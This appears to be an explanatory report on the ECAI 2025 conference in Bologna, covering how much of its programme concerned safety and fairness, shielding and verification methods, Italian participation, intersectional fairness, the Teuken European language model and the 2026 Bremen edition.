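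Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, to test both kinds of reasoning. Openly available models varied considerably and were particularly weak at abduction. The researchers left out closed models to promote open research, so the results don't cover the commercial systems that many people ask for advice. The benchmark measures the quality of a model's advice, not how the model would act on its own.

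### Counting workshops and titles

Seven of the 56 workshops on ECAI 2025's list have explainable AI or explanations in their titles, with applications including medicine and space. Six others covered fairness and bias (AEQUITAS), trustworthy AI in general (TRUST-AI), formal verification (OVERLAY), reliable robots and agents (AREA), security and privacy (SPAIML) and transparency (CLEAR-AI). Together, these 13 workshops make up almost a quarter of the total. None has "safety" or "alignment" in its title.

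The papers are harder to classify. A search of the 624 main-track titles on ECAI 2025's list for the words "safe" and "safety" finds six, or 1%. Besides the papers on ADVICE and on hierarchical verification, they are:

- "Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning"
- "Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning"
- "Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure"
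- "Safe APG", on updating a reinforcement-learning agent securely

Even this count includes papers that use the word in different senses. "Safe policy improvement" usually means that a new strategy is unlikely to perform worse than the old one, whether or not anyone could get hurt.

A search for "alignment" is even less reliable. About a dozen titles contain the word, and in all of them except *Beyond Ethical Alignment* it means matching up images, data or networks.

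The narrow search also misses relevant work. Two more titles mention shields, two are about teaching ethical behaviour to reinforcement-learning agents, and two are about proving properties of neural networks. Adding these and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* brings the count to 13, or 2%. At least ten further titles mention attacks or backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and more than a dozen mention fairness, though some of those are about dividing goods or matching people. The total therefore depends on which topics are included.

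### Risks from advanced AI

No paper, workshop or invited talk has a title that names deception by AI models, human oversight of the most capable systems, or catastrophic risk. A few papers cover related topics. One proposes a "watchdog" for false statements by language-model agents, another studies agents whose communication is misaligned, and a PAIS paper links news reports to a database of AI incidents. At least four main-track papers are about detecting AI-generated images or faces, which is a problem of people misusing AI. Titles can't show what speakers discussed in the workshops, and a paper may deal with one of the three topics without naming it in the title. But if these topics had been a major theme, at least one of about 700 titles would probably mention them.

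The conference programme seems to have included little about the risks from advanced AI. This is weak evidence of the organisers' views, since they could accept only what people submitted. Researchers who study these risks often publish through AI companies or at machine-learning conferences.

It is also right to count work on verification, shields and ethical norms for agents as safety research, even if the papers' titles don't mention safety. But it is unclear whether these methods will work on the systems that cause the most concern, because they require someone to state in advance exactly what counts as unsafe, and a way to check it in a reasonable time.

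Work from 2026 shows progress in making shields easier to use and in learning from experience, though still at a small scale. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that turns a small grid world into a model for PRISM with a single command. PRISM can then calculate the lowest achievable probability that an agent on a slippery cliff will end up in lava, and the user chooses how strict the shield should be. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that estimates the model during training instead of requiring one in advance. In most of the simulated environments, the agent had about as many safety violations as an agent whose shield used the true model. Updating the shield sometimes temporarily worsened performance.

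The methods in both papers are far from being applicable to large language models, though neither paper marks the limit of the field. A computer can list every state of a grid world but not every possible conversation, and "harmful answer" has no definition as exact as "the agent is in the lava". Direct proofs face a similar difficulty. The CIFAR10 verifier ran out of time on 12 of 50 cases, even though the pictures were tiny and their pixels could change by only two brightness steps.

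Shields may be more promising than proofs about whole models, because a shield can check an agent's actions without analysing the network that chose them. For example, it could stop a language-model agent from deleting files or making payments if someone had listed those actions as forbidden. It would do much less against deception, because misleading and honest answers both consist of permitted output.

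## What did hosting the conference mean for AI research in Italy and Europe?

Most public claims about the Bologna edition concerned its size and prestige. According to INESC-ID, *Il Mattino* described the programme as a "map of the future of Artificial Intelligence" and credited the two programme chairs with making it the largest ECAI. The University of Bologna invited people to "inspire new ideas". None of this shows what Italian research gained. AIxIA's 2025 news list includes a call for prizes and the society's elections, but nothing about the conference the society was hosting.

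Smaller details, such as which AIxIA activities moved to Bologna and which Italian groups took part in the programme, are better evidence.

### AIxIA's year without its own conference

AIxIA moved part of its usual programme to ECAI in 2025 and almost certainly held no separate conference that year, though it doesn't seem to have announced a merger with ECAI.

The clearest example is HC@AIxIA+HYDRA, one of the two workshops that ran for the whole first weekend. It combined the meeting of AIxIA's healthcare working group with a workshop on joining two kinds of reasoning: deduction from rules, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines, and induction from examples, such as patient records. In the workshop's ECAI 2025 call for papers, the organisers offered several things to students and young researchers:

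- a cash prize for the best student paper, paid for by AIxIA and the working group
- a section of the programme for people who had attended AIxIA's first summer school on AI for healthcare, in Trento that July
- an invitation for all authors to the working group's annual meeting, straight after the workshop

Authors could submit work in progress or papers they had already published elsewhere, and they needed to register only for the workshops. This mattered because ECAI's main track rejected more than three-quarters of its papers, so it could not replace a national meeting where a first-year PhD student can present an unfinished idea. According to the ECAI 2025 Doctoral Consortium (2025), the consortium also offered PhD students feedback and career advice, but it was open to students from any country.

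Young Italian researchers may also have lost a guaranteed audience at the national conference. Each year AIxIA gives prizes for a master's thesis (€500), a doctoral thesis (€1,000) and the work of a young researcher (€2,000). In its *Bando premi AIIA 2024* (2024), the society promised that winners would receive their certificates and give an invited talk at its Bolzano conference. In the following year's call, AIxIA (2025) offered to refund winners' travel to an award event but did not name the event or mention a talk, though the winners may still have spoken somewhere.

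The effect on membership is unknown, since AIxIA published no figures from before and after the conference. AIxIA's *Rinnovo cariche sociali* (2025) reports that 18 people stood for the board of directors soon after the conference.

AIxIA's new board chose Aniello Murano, one of ECAI's two programme chairs, as a vice-president. The announcement mentions his ECAI role (AIxIA, 2026), but that is not enough to conclude that the role got him the post. Andrea Orlandini (president), Chiara Ghidini (the other vice-president) and Gabriella Cortellessa (secretary) had all helped to organise AIxIA's own conferences. Running a conference seems to be a common route to office in the society, and in 2025 that conference was ECAI.

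### Where Italian groups were visible

In ECAI 2025's reviewing body, nine of the 74 listed area chairs had an Italian affiliation, including one who also worked at Oxford. So did about 40 of the roughly 260 senior committee members, or 16%. Across both groups, these researchers came from institutions all over Italy, and only four were from the University of Bologna. The list of accepted papers doesn't give authors' institutions, so it can't be used to work out Italy's share of the 624 main-track papers.

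At least eleven of the 56 workshops had an organiser at an Italian institution. Orlandini, who works at Italy's National Research Council, helped run the one on formal verification. Several Italian committee members also had papers in the main track. Alfonso Gerevini and Ivan Serina of Brescia worked on plans that still work after failures, Riccardo Guidotti of Pisa worked on explaining a model's decisions about groups, and Viviana Mascardi of Genoa worked on talking to software agents in ordinary language. Gianluigi Greco, AIxIA's president at the time, co-wrote a paper on predicting wildfire risk.

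Italian researchers were clearly well represented. It is harder to say that hosting was the reason, because Italy already had a large AI community, and isolating the effect of hosting would require the same counts for the earlier ECAI conferences in Kraków or Santiago.

One prize can be linked to an Italian university. The University of Milano-Bicocca announced in 2025 that Marco Locatelli, Arjen Hommersom, Roberto Clemens Cerioli, Daniela Besozzi and Fabio Stella had won the best paper award at HC@AIxIA+HYDRA. Stella was also one of the workshop's six organisers. Their paper is about learning a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for making a series of decisions without seeing the true situation.

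A doctor is often in that position. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 20% of those who don't. After a positive result, the chance rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. A POMDP updates its estimate like this after every observation, and models how each treatment might change the patient's condition. It can then compare treating now with doing another test first.

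The probabilities are hard to obtain. With five stages of a disease and three treatments, a table of how patients move between stages has 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 entries, and some combinations may hardly ever occur in a hospital's records. A doctor may know that certain changes are impossible or very unlikely, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. This is the appeal of the "expert-guided" learning in the paper's title, but a mistaken expert can build an error into the model.

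### Fairness to groups within groups

Luca Giuliani and Michele Lombardi, the latter from the University of Bologna, had a main-track paper called "Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness By Constructing A Maximal Correlation Latent Space". Intersectional fairness means fairness to combinations of groups, such as women born abroad, as well as to women and to people born abroad separately. A system can pass the separate checks and fail the combined one. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

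| | Born in Italy | Born abroad | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Women | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

A woman born in Italy has a 40% chance of a loan, compared with 60% for a man born in Italy. But an auditor who compares only men with women, or only people born in Italy with people born abroad, finds no difference.

Ordinary correlation misses this too. The correlation between approval and sex is zero, and so is the correlation between approval and birthplace. Maximal correlation is a stronger measure. For two quantities *X* and *Y*, it is the largest correlation that any pair of functions can produce:

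ρ(*X*, *Y*) = max corr(*f*(*X*), *g*(*Y*)), over all functions *f* and *g* whose values vary

Here *X* is an applicant's sex and birthplace together, and *Y* is the bank's decision. The best *f* gives +1 to men born in Italy and women born abroad, and −1 to everyone else. The approval rate is 60% in the first set and 40% in the second, so the correlation is 0.2. The measure is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent, which here means all four groups have the same approval rate.

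Giuliani and Lombardi use maximal correlation to construct a latent space, a set of internal coordinates in which a model represents its data. A single measure is attractive because the number of combinations of characteristics grows quickly. Five characteristics with four possible values each produce 1,024 groups (4⁵), too many for an auditor to compare by hand. But many groups would contain only a few people, so a search over all possible functions will find some correlation by chance. Any method of this kind has to limit the functions it considers or risk correcting for noise.

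The bank also can't use the mathematics to decide which kind of equality it owes its applicants. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60 of 100 in another, a bank that could predict this perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Every reliable borrower would get a loan. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some reliable borrowers or lend to some unreliable ones.

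The choice between those outcomes depends on the law and on what people think is just. Roberta Calegari, who co-organised the AEQUITAS workshop on fairness, addressed both in "AI Fairness Compliance", a main-track paper on bringing social and legal perspectives into fairness metrics.

### Europe's position

EurAI and CAIRNE, a European network of AI researchers formerly called CLAIRE, organised a panel called "The Future of AI in Europe and Beyond". Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University moderated it. The panel's premise, according to ECAI 2025's *EurAI & CAIRNE Event* (2025), was that European AI capabilities "are still lagging behind those of the US and China" despite large investments. The organisers added that it was unclear when or how AI systems built to European standards and values would become available.

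Their questions for the panel included whether Europe should worry about its growing dependence on AI "made elsewhere", especially in the public sector, and what to do about it. They also asked whether research was suffering because everyone was "betting on the same horse", and why people should pursue AI at all. The announcement names no one under its heading for panellists and doesn't include their answers.

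Capability and dependence are different problems, though the panel's description doesn't separate them. A city council can download an open American or Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't cut off access, but this brings Europe no closer to building such a model itself. A European model solves that problem but may be less capable. The conference itself depended partly on the Chinese company Huawei, its largest commercial sponsor.

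The main track included "Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct: Towards European LLMs", an attempt at a European model. ECAI 2025 lists 40 authors for the paper, the first of whom is Mehdi Ali of the Lamarr Institute in Germany. Both models have about seven billion parameters (the "7B" in their names), which are the numbers that training adjusts. The Base version learned to continue text, and the Instruct version was trained further to follow requests.

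The team designed Teuken for all 24 official EU languages. About 60% of its training data was in languages other than English, and the team built a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to break words in other languages into more pieces. If a Finnish text needs twice as many pieces as its English translation, the model can process only half as much of it at once. In the standard design, comparing every piece with every other also takes four times as much computation. A better tokenizer therefore makes a model cheaper and more useful for speakers of smaller languages, even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

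Teuken is a serious attempt to address the language problem, but with seven billion parameters it was never likely to close the capability gap. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American, and the strongest with downloadable weights are Chinese.

### Policy and industry events

The organisers also planned sessions for policymakers and companies, but it is unclear how many took place. The main evidence is the draft timetable, which, according to ECAI 2025's news page, they first released on 14 August, more than two months before the conference.

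That ECAI 2025 timetable lists a European Commission event without a question mark, like the Huawei event. The uncertain items, which have question marks, include the regulation panel, a panel on AI's economic impact, a session on an EU "ethical roadmap" and one for the European Research Council, which funds basic research. The panel on the future of AI also had a question mark, but it later got a moderator and a detailed description, so at least that plan became firmer.

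None of the other sessions can be treated as confirmed. The attendees' posts that AIhub collected after the conference mention papers, prizes and a workshop, but no policy or industry session. This is very weak evidence that those sessions didn't happen, since there are only a handful of posts and they could easily have left out a side event. Still, a listing in the timetable is not enough to count a Commission event or a regulation panel among the benefits of hosting. Even if the Huawei event went ahead, an afternoon session run by a company would not amount to a research partnership with an Italian university.

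### From Bologna to Bremen

The next edition took place in Bremen from 15 to 21 August 2026, jointly with IJCAI. EurAI names Francesca Toni of Imperial College London as conference chair and Diego Calvanese of the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano as programme chair. This was the second year running that a researcher at an Italian university helped lead the selection of papers. That suggests Italian AI research has some standing in the field, but no evidence links Calvanese's appointment to the Bologna conference.

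No workshop in Bologna had "safe" or "safety" in its title. The 2026 conference, held jointly with IJCAI, included a "Safe Agents Roadmap Workshop" in its opening weekend, according to *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a series of daily reports by the German computer science society, Gesellschaft für Informatik. There is little reason to credit Bologna with any change, because interest in the subject had grown in the meantime and the joint conference also drew on IJCAI's community.

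The healthcare workshop's organisers announced on its ECAI 2025 website that HC@AIxIA 2026 would be held with AIxIA's own conference in Perugia. They didn't take the workshop to Bremen as part of ECAI.
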